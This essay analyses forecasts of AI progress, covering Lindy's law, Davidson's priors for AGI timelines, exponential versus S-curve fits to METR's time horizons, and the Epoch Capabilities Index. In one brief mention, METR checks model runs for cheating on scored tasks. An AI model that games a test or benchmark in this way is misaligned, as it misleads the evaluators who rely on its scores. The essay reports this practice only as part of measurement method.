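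The forecast also depends on what counts as an ending. Alexander describes it as the time until the trend "changes shape", which can include speeding up. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before would arguably count as the end of the old trend. The 22 percent is therefore the chance of any change in shape, and the chance of a slowdown must be lower unless every ending is a slowdown. Mandelbrot's version of the formula, in which the *mean* remaining life is seven years, would raise the chance of an ending within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40 percent.

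The start date makes at least as much difference:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it lasts ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, when AI research began as a field | 70 years | 3% | 88% |
| 2012, when neural networks won over the field | 14 years | 12.5% | 58% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model | 2 years | 50% | 17% |

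Each of these dates belongs to a different trend, so no fact about AI makes one of them correct. Someone who asks whether neural networks will keep getting better can reasonably start in 2012, but there are only about two years of evidence on whether they'll keep improving as quickly as they have since reasoning models appeared. The past therefore supports the claim that AI will keep improving more than it supports claims about how fast, and it gives the least support to the claim that the latest, fastest rate will continue. Anthropic's doubled pace is only about a year old, so on this reasoning it has roughly an even chance of lasting another year.

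A related rule of thumb is to extend a trend only as far forward as the data reach back. Under Gott's formula, the trend has a 50 percent chance of continuing that far, which makes the forecast a reasonable bet. It has a 25 percent chance of continuing three times as far.

### Old dogs and presidents

Gott has tested the formula several times. On the day his paper appeared, 44 plays were running on and off Broadway. He predicted with 95 percent confidence that each would keep running for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already had. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all within those limits. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that the prediction also held for almost 95 percent of the 313 heads of state and government then in power.

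The tests were successful, but the limits are extremely wide. For a seven-year-old trend in AI, they run from about nine weeks to 273 years, so a forecast could pass such a test and still be useless to anyone planning for the 2030s.

In 1999 the physicist Carlton Caves devised a harder test. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's formula gives every dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog wouldn't live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. If the formula held for these dogs, Gott could expect to win $3,000 in total. He declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the formula was for a dog picked at random. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs died before reaching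 twice their age.

Both men had a point. If someone guesses that every dog will live as long again as it already has, the guesses will be too low for puppies and too high for old dogs. Of all the guesses made throughout the dogs' lives, half will be too low and half too high, so the formula is right about the whole collection, as Gott said. But people nearly always want a forecast for one dog whose age they know, and the formula can be badly wrong for that dog. Applied to people, it gives a woman turning 50 a one in three chance of reaching 150.

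Caves traces the problem to the moment when the observer learns the age. Before that, the probabilities follow from the observer's random arrival alone. From the age, the observer learns only that the total lifespan is at least that long, and the rest of the forecast comes from what they already believed about lifespans. Gott's formula then follows only from one particular prior, which favours no timescale over any other. That prior suits a geyser on an unknown planet but not a dog, because we already know roughly how long dogs live.

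In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland defend Gott against the charge that he meant his formula to replace ordinary evidence. They point out that he prefers actual data wherever there are any. His forecasts of how much longer President Bill Clinton would stay in office, made for a date 127 days into Clinton's presidency, show how much data can narrow the range. The formula alone gave between 3 and 4,953 days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the rules of the constitution and the chances of re-election, death and resignation gave between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton stayed for another 2,795 days.

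AI is more like Clinton's presidency than like the geyser, because people know some of the relevant timescales. For example, the cost of the largest AI supercomputers can't keep doubling every year until 2035. Gott's formula would give a seven-year-old trend a 44 percent chance of lasting until then, which is far too high for the cost trend but not obviously too high for the trend in capabilities, since better algorithms could sustain the capabilities trend after spending levels off.

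### Who asks, and when

The other assumption is that the observer has arrived at a random time. Gott wouldn't use his formula on a friend's marriage during the wedding, because guests come to see the beginning. Monton and Kierland describe a tour bus that takes visitors to watch a geyser start erupting. After the first few minutes, the visitors have learned nothing about how long the eruption will last, because they would have seen those minutes regardless of its length.

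People don't choose at random when to discuss a trend in AI. A trend that ends after a year rarely attracts a debate about its future, so a trend that people are debating has usually lasted a while already. The forecast should therefore leave out the years that brought the trend to their attention. Someone who singled out language models in 2020 should start counting in 2021, which leaves about five years. That raises the chance of the trend ending within two years from 22 to about 29 percent. The correction is modest, and it shrinks every year that the trend continues.

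The problem would be more serious if people discussed a trend most when it was most striking, and if trends were most striking shortly before they ended, as with investment bubbles. The formula would then be too optimistic, and we couldn't tell by how much from its numbers alone. But language models were already very striking in 2023, after ChatGPT, and anyone who took that as a sign that the trend would soon end would have been wrong for more than three years.

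### Counting the years without human-level AI

A sceptic can use the same kind of reasoning to argue against fast progress. AI researchers have been trying to build a machine with the full range of human mental abilities since 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed attempt, the rule of succession gives them a 1/72 chance (about 1.4 percent) of succeeding in the next year and a 10/81 chance (about 12 percent) of succeeding in the next ten years.

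Long droughts can mislead in the same way as long runs. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs hadn't won baseball's World Series for a century, and Gott's formula gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a title. They won in 2016. Caves points out that if all 30 clubs were equally likely to win each year, the chance of going another 99 years without a title would be only 3.5 percent.

The most careful version of the sceptic's calculation is in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only two things each year: how much work and computing power was going into AI, and whether anyone had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater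 cost. He then asked what this person should have believed in 2021.

The plain rule of succession gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, but Davidson found that figure hard to defend. Before the first attempt, the rule gives success a 50 percent chance. The person in isolation would therefore have expected even odds of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten. Cutting time up differently would also have changed the answer. With monthly attempts, the chance of success in the first decade rises to 99 percent. (After a long record the length of an attempt hardly matters, but here there is no record yet.)

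So Davidson let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first attempt, which he called the first-trial probability. If it is 1/*N*, then in his preferred version the chance on the next attempt after *n* failures is

1 / (*N* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case in which *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice was 300, so 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. That gives about a 4 percent chance by 2036. This figure is low mostly because the starting guess was low. The failures had very little effect because 64 years without success is unsurprising for a project expected to take centuries.

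That makes the starting guess the most important part of the calculation, and Davidson had only weak evidence for it. He compared AGI research with other ambitious scientific efforts, such as the progress from the first powered flights to the moon landing. His supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists several such successes, which took 78 years on average. He admitted that he picked them because they had succeeded, and he divided the conservative estimate by three to allow for that. He also considered how often technology transforms work and society, which pointed to a yearly chance below 1/130. Another comparison was with mathematics, where about 1 in 170 well-known open conjectures is settled each year, though he acknowledged that solving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

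The choice of what to count as an attempt also mattered. Instead of calendar years, a forecaster can count each percentage increase in the total work that AI researchers have done, or in the computing power behind the largest systems. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, which packs many attempts into the years after 2020. These were his results for the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
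|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. A later start makes AGI look more likely because it leaves fewer failures on the record, but the effect is small unless the first-trial probability is high. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and calendar years as attempts, starting in 1956 or in 2000 gives the same 1.5 percent. Under Lindy's law, a later start has the opposite effect because it leaves less success on the record.

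Davidson combined these versions and assigned an initial 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036. These figures predate ChatGPT, and he meant them as a starting point for people to revise.

The argument about random observers can also be used against forecasts of a long wait. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that many more people care about when AI will arrive near the end of the wait than earlier in it. If their number grows exponentially, half of all the people who ever ask the question do so in the last doubling period before AGI arrives. But this assumes that interest keeps growing until then. Interest also surged in earlier AI booms, and AGI didn't follow.

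### How far evidence should move these forecasts

Lindy's law predicts that AI will keep improving in the same way, while the count of failures predicts that it will keep falling short of AGI. Both predictions can be true, since AI could easily improve for another ten years without reaching AGI. It could also reach AGI in three years and then level off.

Neither method uses any information about how far AI has come. Suppose a marathon runner has been going for three hours. Lindy's law gives her an even chance of running for at least three more hours. The rule of succession, applied to 180 minutes without a finish, gives her a 1 in 182 chance of finishing in the next minute. A spectator who sees her pass the 41-kilometre mark can ignore both and expect her to finish in about five minutes.

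AI has a much less reliable set of markers, because nobody knows exactly where the finish is. But a forecaster who counts only failures has to treat 2026 like 1957, because AGI didn't exist in either year. Davidson listed this as one of the weaknesses of his own method, which leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is getting there. Some people consider that the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still so far from AGI. The same kind of evidence now counts much more in the other direction, because AI is solving famous open problems in mathematics and doing a growing share of AI research.

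A rough calculation shows how much such evidence can matter. Suppose someone starts with the 12 percent chance of AGI within ten years and judges recent progress to be five times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Bayes' theorem raises her estimate to 41 percent. If she thinks the progress is only twice as likely, her estimate rises to 22 percent. Nobody can measure this ratio precisely, and people who think today's AI lacks something important will choose a lower one. But the ratio deserves more argument than whether the count should begin in 1956 or 2000.

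Evidence about causes should affect the trend forecast in a similar way. For the next two years, companies' chip orders, building plans and finances are better guides than the trend's age. Over twenty years, that evidence is weaker and the choice of prior matters more, but Lindy's law is also least reliable over such long periods. Ord warns that long-range Lindy forecasts depend on lifespans far beyond any that people have observed, and that some new limit could cut those lifespans short.

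## Telling an exponential curve from an S-curve

Lindy's law uses only a trend's age, but a forecaster who has the data can also check the shape of the curve for signs that growth is slowing. People who distrust AI forecasts often say that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off. That is true of anything that uses up a limited resource, but it is hard to tell from the early part of a curve when the slowdown will come.

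### Why the early data look the same

An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every period. If it starts at 1 and doubles each period, its height after *t* periods is

2ᵗ

The most common S-curve, the logistic curve, also has a ceiling, *K*. With the same start and the same early growth, its height is

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) / 2ᵗ)

Epidemics often follow an S-curve. At first, almost everyone an infected person meets can catch the disease, so cases multiply. Later, many of the people they meet have already had it, and growth slows. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the curve has reached. It has fallen by a tenth when the curve is a tenth of the way up, and by half at the halfway mark. Each period adds more than the last until that halfway mark, called the inflection point, and less after it.

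| Periods | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five periods, the two S-curves differ by about 3 percent, although one ceiling is a thousand times as high as the other. Measurements of AI are nowhere near that precise. The best-known series is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A research note from METR (2026) puts the uncertainty from the choice of tasks alone at often a factor of two in either direction. In the table, the lower S-curve doesn't fall to half the height of the exponential until the tenth period, when it has already reached its inflection point. (Many readings together can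 reveal a smaller gap than one reading can, provided they don't all share the same error.)

The doubling time is a better warning sign of an S-curve than the height. On a logistic curve, it lengthens from the start, though at first by too little to notice. Forecasters can also measure it fairly well for AI. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. A systematic error in those times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

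### Tests that stop at 100 percent

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, so their scores have to level off. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes this point against Ethan Mollick, a management professor who had said several such scores were rising exponentially. One of his charts showed GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI's work with that of human experts in many occupations. The chart's exponential curve would have passed 100 percent around 21 April 2026. The essay concludes that logistic curves suit these scores better, and that AI's improvement is therefore slowing.

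The essay is right about the curves, but the ceiling here is the test's maximum score. If a model scores 94 percent, its successor can gain at most six points, however much better it is. A slowdown near the top of a benchmark is therefore little evidence that AI progress is slowing.

METR's time-horizon measure has no fixed maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, points out that it could rise without limit while ability stays finite. An AI that could do every task human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. So this measure needn't follow the rule that exponentials become S-curves, which holds for chips and electricity.

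### An S-curve fitted to METR's results

The most prominent attempt to find an S-curve in AI progress is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania. It used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a logistic curve, estimating its ceiling, steepness and midpoint from the data. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. On this reading, growth had already stopped accelerating and might soon level off.

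This implies a low ceiling, which they didn't emphasise. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the inflection point, and it had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If GPT-5 lies near the curve, the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues also wrote that METR had considered a sigmoid and put its inflection point far in the future, but the appendix they cite contains no such estimate. In it, METR notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau will come. METR chose an exponential because it fitted well with only two adjustable numbers. With just 11 leading models in the original data, a more flexible curve was likely to fit the noise.

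METR's own case against the logistic curve is partly mistaken too. The FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the curve "a poor fit" because growth hasn't slowed. But a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits early data just as well as an exponential does, as the table above shows. METR's better argument is that when only the early part of the curve is available, small changes in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

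The disagreement also comes from how each group measured errors. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the horizons themselves, so missing by 20 minutes counted equally for every model. METR needed tasks lasting seconds to measure GPT-2's horizon, so almost any curve that starts near zero fits it well on this scale. The last few models therefore largely determine the result. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a doubling from two seconds to four the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two. METR's choice is more natural for testing whether horizons keep doubling, but it gives less influence to recent models, where a slowdown would first appear.

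### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues had a second, more interesting model, which separates what a language model can do without step-by-step reasoning from what it gains by being trained to reason:

horizon = *a* × base × (1 + *b* × reasoning)

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the data, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. In the main version, base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time. The estimated inflection point for base ability is 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. For reasoning it is 6 June 2026, which was then four months away. In this account, reasoning kept overall progress going just as the gains from larger models and more data ran out.

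They also proved that when several S-curves level off one after another, their product grows exponentially at first, slows as each one levels off, and stops growing after the last. A series of inventions, each with a limited effect, can therefore look for a while like one steady exponential. The next stretch of the curve depends on whether another invention on the scale of reasoning is coming, which is largely the coin-flip question again. Ge and colleagues leave that question to others, but their model contains only two components, so its forecast assumes that no such invention is coming.

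The evidence for this particular shape is weak. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the model by their average squared error in predicting the horizons. The error was 204 with two S-curves, 512 with a more flexible curve, and 2,875 with two exponentials, compared with 340 for METR's single exponential. The version with two exponentials includes a single exponential as a special case, when *b* is zero, so it should never do worse if both are fitted to the same target. It did worse here because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the pass-or-fail results on individual tasks, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair, that their models have more adjustable numbers, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

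They also called continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint" and said they didn't mean to discount METR's study. The title became bolder when the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper in 2026, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract repeats that the inflection point has passed, but still gives the aim as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The analysis supports that aim much better than it supports the title, because data consistent with both curves can't show that growth isn't exponential.

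### What the next models did

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, called the preprint an amusing case of "exponential blindness". In his FAI essay *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), he says that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend on the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". In May METR reported a time horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The 16-hour estimate is more than three times the ceiling that the single S-curve implies.

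Hammond's criticism holds against the single S-curve but was premature against the two-part model. That model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so no release in February could have shown which was right. By May, both projections were too low. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach only about seven hours in July 2026, less than half of what Mythos Preview had already reached.

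The trend has continued since then. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the doubling time has shortened, whereas it should lengthen near a ceiling. METR separately found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, which is further evidence against a slowdown.

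Ge and colleagues were right, though, that reasoning models changed the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a stricter test to eight curves, fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following months' results. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth. Both analyses split the history in almost the same way, but Ge and colleagues expected the gains from reasoning to run out soon, while Epoch AI's lines do not level off.

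None of the eight curves Epoch AI tested was an S-curve, so its test doesn't show that an S-curve would have predicted badly. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared an S-curve with a steady exponential, an accelerating curve and a more flexible curve. It found that the data couldn't distinguish between them and concluded, "Your priors rule here." This is a practical case of Goodman's grue problem, in which people have real reasons to believe in the rival patterns.

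### Solar panels, birth rates and aircraft

Scott Alexander ranks the preprint first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame" on Astral Codex Ten. Second are the solar power forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency. Edition after edition showed new installations levelling off at about their current pace, but they kept growing. The agency presents many of these projections as scenarios based on government policies, which makes the errors more excusable, though the projections were still no more useful to anyone who relied on them. Third is the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to flatten out in countries where they then kept falling.

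Both trends have to end, because solar panels can't supply more electricity than people can use and a birth rate can't fall below zero. But neither trend was close to those limits when forecasters expected it to flatten. Solar power still supplied a small share of the world's electricity, and panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, so growth in one year helped cause growth in the next. For birth rates, nobody knew of anything that would stop a fall at 1.5 children per woman rather than at 1. In South Korea the rate fell to about 0.7 before it began to recover. Alexander thinks the decline there may have ended, while the rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

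The airspeed record, by contrast, did level off. Alexander describes it as the work of three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits, and then something better replaced it. This is the pattern in Ge and colleagues' model, and it produced a rising curve for decades, until the replacements stopped. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the current record for a jet aircraft, about 3,500 kilometres an hour, in 1976.

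Faster flight was physically possible, since an experimental rocket plane, the X-15, had flown at twice that speed in 1967. But air heats an aircraft's skin more and more as its speed rises, so each further gain needed more expensive materials and more fuel, and few customers would pay for it. The heating and the lack of buyers were good grounds in 1976 to expect a plateau. Somebody who looked only at the curve, and reasoned that a new technology had always replaced the last, would have been wrong for the next fifty years.

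Knowledge of the causes, not the shape of the curve, separated these cases in advance. Solar power had falling costs and plenty of room to grow, while faster aircraft had rising costs and few buyers. So far, demand for AI looks more like demand for solar power, because companies and investors are still increasing their spending on AI. But the airspeed record shows that demand can weaken even when a better technology is physically possible.

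Alexander's list can't show how often people who predict a plateau are wrong, because he chose cases in which they were wrong. A critic could make an opposite list of people who extended a curve too far. It might start with the 1960s American plan for an airliner that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound, which Congress stopped funding in 1971.

### The trillion-pound baby

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the excitement over Mythos Preview's time horizon by describing what he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling at that rate. If it did, a baby born at seven and a half pounds would weigh a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. Marcus thinks people make the same mistake when they assume that AI's early doublings will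 continue indefinitely, or forecast annual revenue of $2 trillion for Anthropic in 2030.

This is a better analogy than the coin flip, because a baby's growth has a lasting cause, so last month's growth is evidence about next month's. The mistake in the trillion-pound forecast is to ignore how that growth ends. Billions of babies have already grown up, so we know roughly how large adults are and when people stop growing.

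People know how big human adults get, but nobody has seen a mature AI industry, so comparing AI to a growing baby supports a forecast of a slowdown only if someone can identify what would correspond to adulthood in AI. Anyone who keeps weighing a baby will also soon see its growth slow, because the second doubling takes about two years. The doubling time of AI's time horizons has instead become shorter.

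That is good evidence that AI isn't near the top of a single S-curve, but weaker evidence against the multiplied S-curves of Ge and colleagues. A new invention can speed up progress for a while even if no later invention does so again. The switch from propellers to jets made the airspeed record rise faster, but the record levelled off within a few decades.

Marcus does suggest several things that might end the growth:

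- **Energy and chips could run short.** Forecasters can measure these limits and put rough dates on them, at least for spending.
- **Companies may be training for the tests.** That would make the scores misleading as a guide to useful work, but it wouldn't necessarily make them level off.
- **Automatic checking may not work outside fields such as programming and mathematics.** Progress could then slow in some kinds of work and continue in others. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work in METR's November update. This fits Marcus's suggestion, though a low score doesn't show that progress has stopped.
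- **Current methods may be unable to fix some weaknesses,** such as made-up facts. Fixing them would then have to wait for a new method.

Only the shortage of energy and chips has even a rough date. Marcus is right that AI progress can't continue at an exponential rate forever, and people who extend the curve for decades need to explain why none of these limits would stop it. But we can't infer from this whether growth will end in 2027 or 2047, and the forecasts that Ge and colleagues criticised cover only a few years.

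A forecast from early 2026 is a more useful version of Marcus's argument. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. As Toby Ord described, spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total budget only while it is a small part of that budget. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, but the forecast runs through the end of 2027.

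## What the trend lines measure and what they leave out

Even if a forecaster correctly predicts that METR's time horizon will reach a month of human work next year, she can't predict what AI will do in offices and laboratories without also knowing what a one-month horizon means outside METR's tests. When METR announced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that capabilities were clearly rising very fast in some sense, but that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact". Models at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job.

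### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow attempt matters less than in an ordinary average.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the 228 tasks that METR used until May 2026. People typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

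Each AI model then gets six tries at every task. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and the chance of success is one half. (This curve describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths. The dispute over S-curves is about how horizons change from one model to the next.)

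METR also publishes the point where the curve crosses 80 percent. For GPT-5, the two horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Only one logistic curve passes through both points, with *β* at about 0.56, so we can calculate the rest of it:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | GPT-5's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
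| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours | 25% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The same curve would put GPT-5's 99 percent horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish that figure for any model, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

The 50 percent in a 50 percent horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance on any one of them can be far from even. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would be quite reliable for someone who knew in advance which tasks it could do, but anyone else would have to check everything. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends working, and AI agents are typically several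 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR doesn't use release dates when it calculates horizons, so Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as something METR observed and criticize how people interpret it.

### The latest horizons and their uncertainty

METR first found that horizons doubled about every seven months. The plot showed a doubling every four months before the November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and Faisal gives 3.6 months after it. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, a four-month one by 8, and a 3.6-month one by 10. Even the small change from 4 to 3.6 months doubles the growth forecast over three years, from about 500-fold to 1,000-fold.

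The horizons of the best models are much less certain than the doubling time. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the latest rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the test had few very long tasks, METR more often had to guess how long those would take a person, and the model could already do most of the test.

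The November update added much longer tasks, which should help METR tell the best models apart. But METR still had to estimate how long these tasks would take people, so GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week depends partly on those estimates.

The doubling time held up in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's earlier data, but the horizons changed more. Uncertainty about human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since a task that many people fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but METR hasn't published the data needed to check this.

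### Witkin's criticism of the tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure has too many faults to support any meaningful conclusion. METR's tasks don't involve working with other people or AI agents, rarely penalize a single mistake, and mostly take place in settings that don't change unless the AI changes them. METR's first paper had listed these differences from real work and scored the tasks for "messiness". No model in that paper succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the main result.

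Witkin also objects to how METR timed people. For the 97 tasks that supplied most of the points on the original graph, METR had 286 successful timings, or about three per task, mostly from people it found through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin argues that an average participant earned more by working slowly. When METR compared some of these participants with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast.

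METR didn't comment on Witkin's article, but it has answered several of these points elsewhere. It agrees that its timings probably overstate how long an expert would take, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. In the original paper, it argued that the forecast would still hold even if the horizons were wrong by a factor of ten. If every horizon is ten times too long, the doubling time stays the same, and AI reaches any given level 3.3 doublings later, or one year at 3.6 months per doubling.

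Witkin replies that the errors may vary by task, since expert knowledge may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a long one. If so, METR's method exaggerates the growth of horizons as well as their length. That is correct, but the effect on growth is smaller than one might expect. Suppose experts are no faster than METR's participants on one-minute tasks but ten times as fast on 16-hour tasks, with the advantage growing smoothly in between. The doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 5.4, and horizons would still grow more than fourfold a year.

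Witkin's point about leaked answers is harder to quantify. He estimates that about a third of those 97 tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised in training, and that nearly another third are themselves public. Newer models could do better partly because they have seen more of the answers. Memorised answers can't explain how AI solved open problems in mathematics, but they could still have raised the horizons.

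Witkin's criticisms are good reasons not to treat a five-hour horizon as five hours of a professional's work. They don't support his claim that the graph contains almost no information. For that to be true, the faults he identifies would also have to explain most of the models' apparent improvement. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed a lot, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

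### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks and doesn't rely on human times. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* scores 50 percent. If *α* is 1, models one, two and three units more capable score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit a large table of results, which allows it to compare models that took different tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

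In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later that month. GPT-5, from August 2025, has a score of 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and an earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, so the 16 percent difference in scores doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is 16 percent more capable. Comparing the gain with the index's own history is more informative. The 24 points took 15 months, and would have taken about 20 at the earlier rate, when the best score was rising by about 14 points a year.

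Nguyen and Fithian describe the choice between the two measures as a trade-off. METR expresses ability in hours, which people understand, but it can only use tasks that it can time people on. Epoch AI can include many more kinds of tests, but a point on its index has no meaning outside the index.

### Steady on one scale, explosive on another

GPT-6 Astra scores 19 points above GPT-5 on the ECI, a pace only slightly faster than the usual 14 points a year. On METR's measure, its time horizon is about 17 times as long as GPT-5's. The same two models fall on a fairly straight line in a chart of ECI scores and on a steeply rising curve in a chart of horizons in hours.

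The charts are consistent with each other. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about four times, and the index rose between four and five points per doubling. If that relationship holds, steady growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in horizons.

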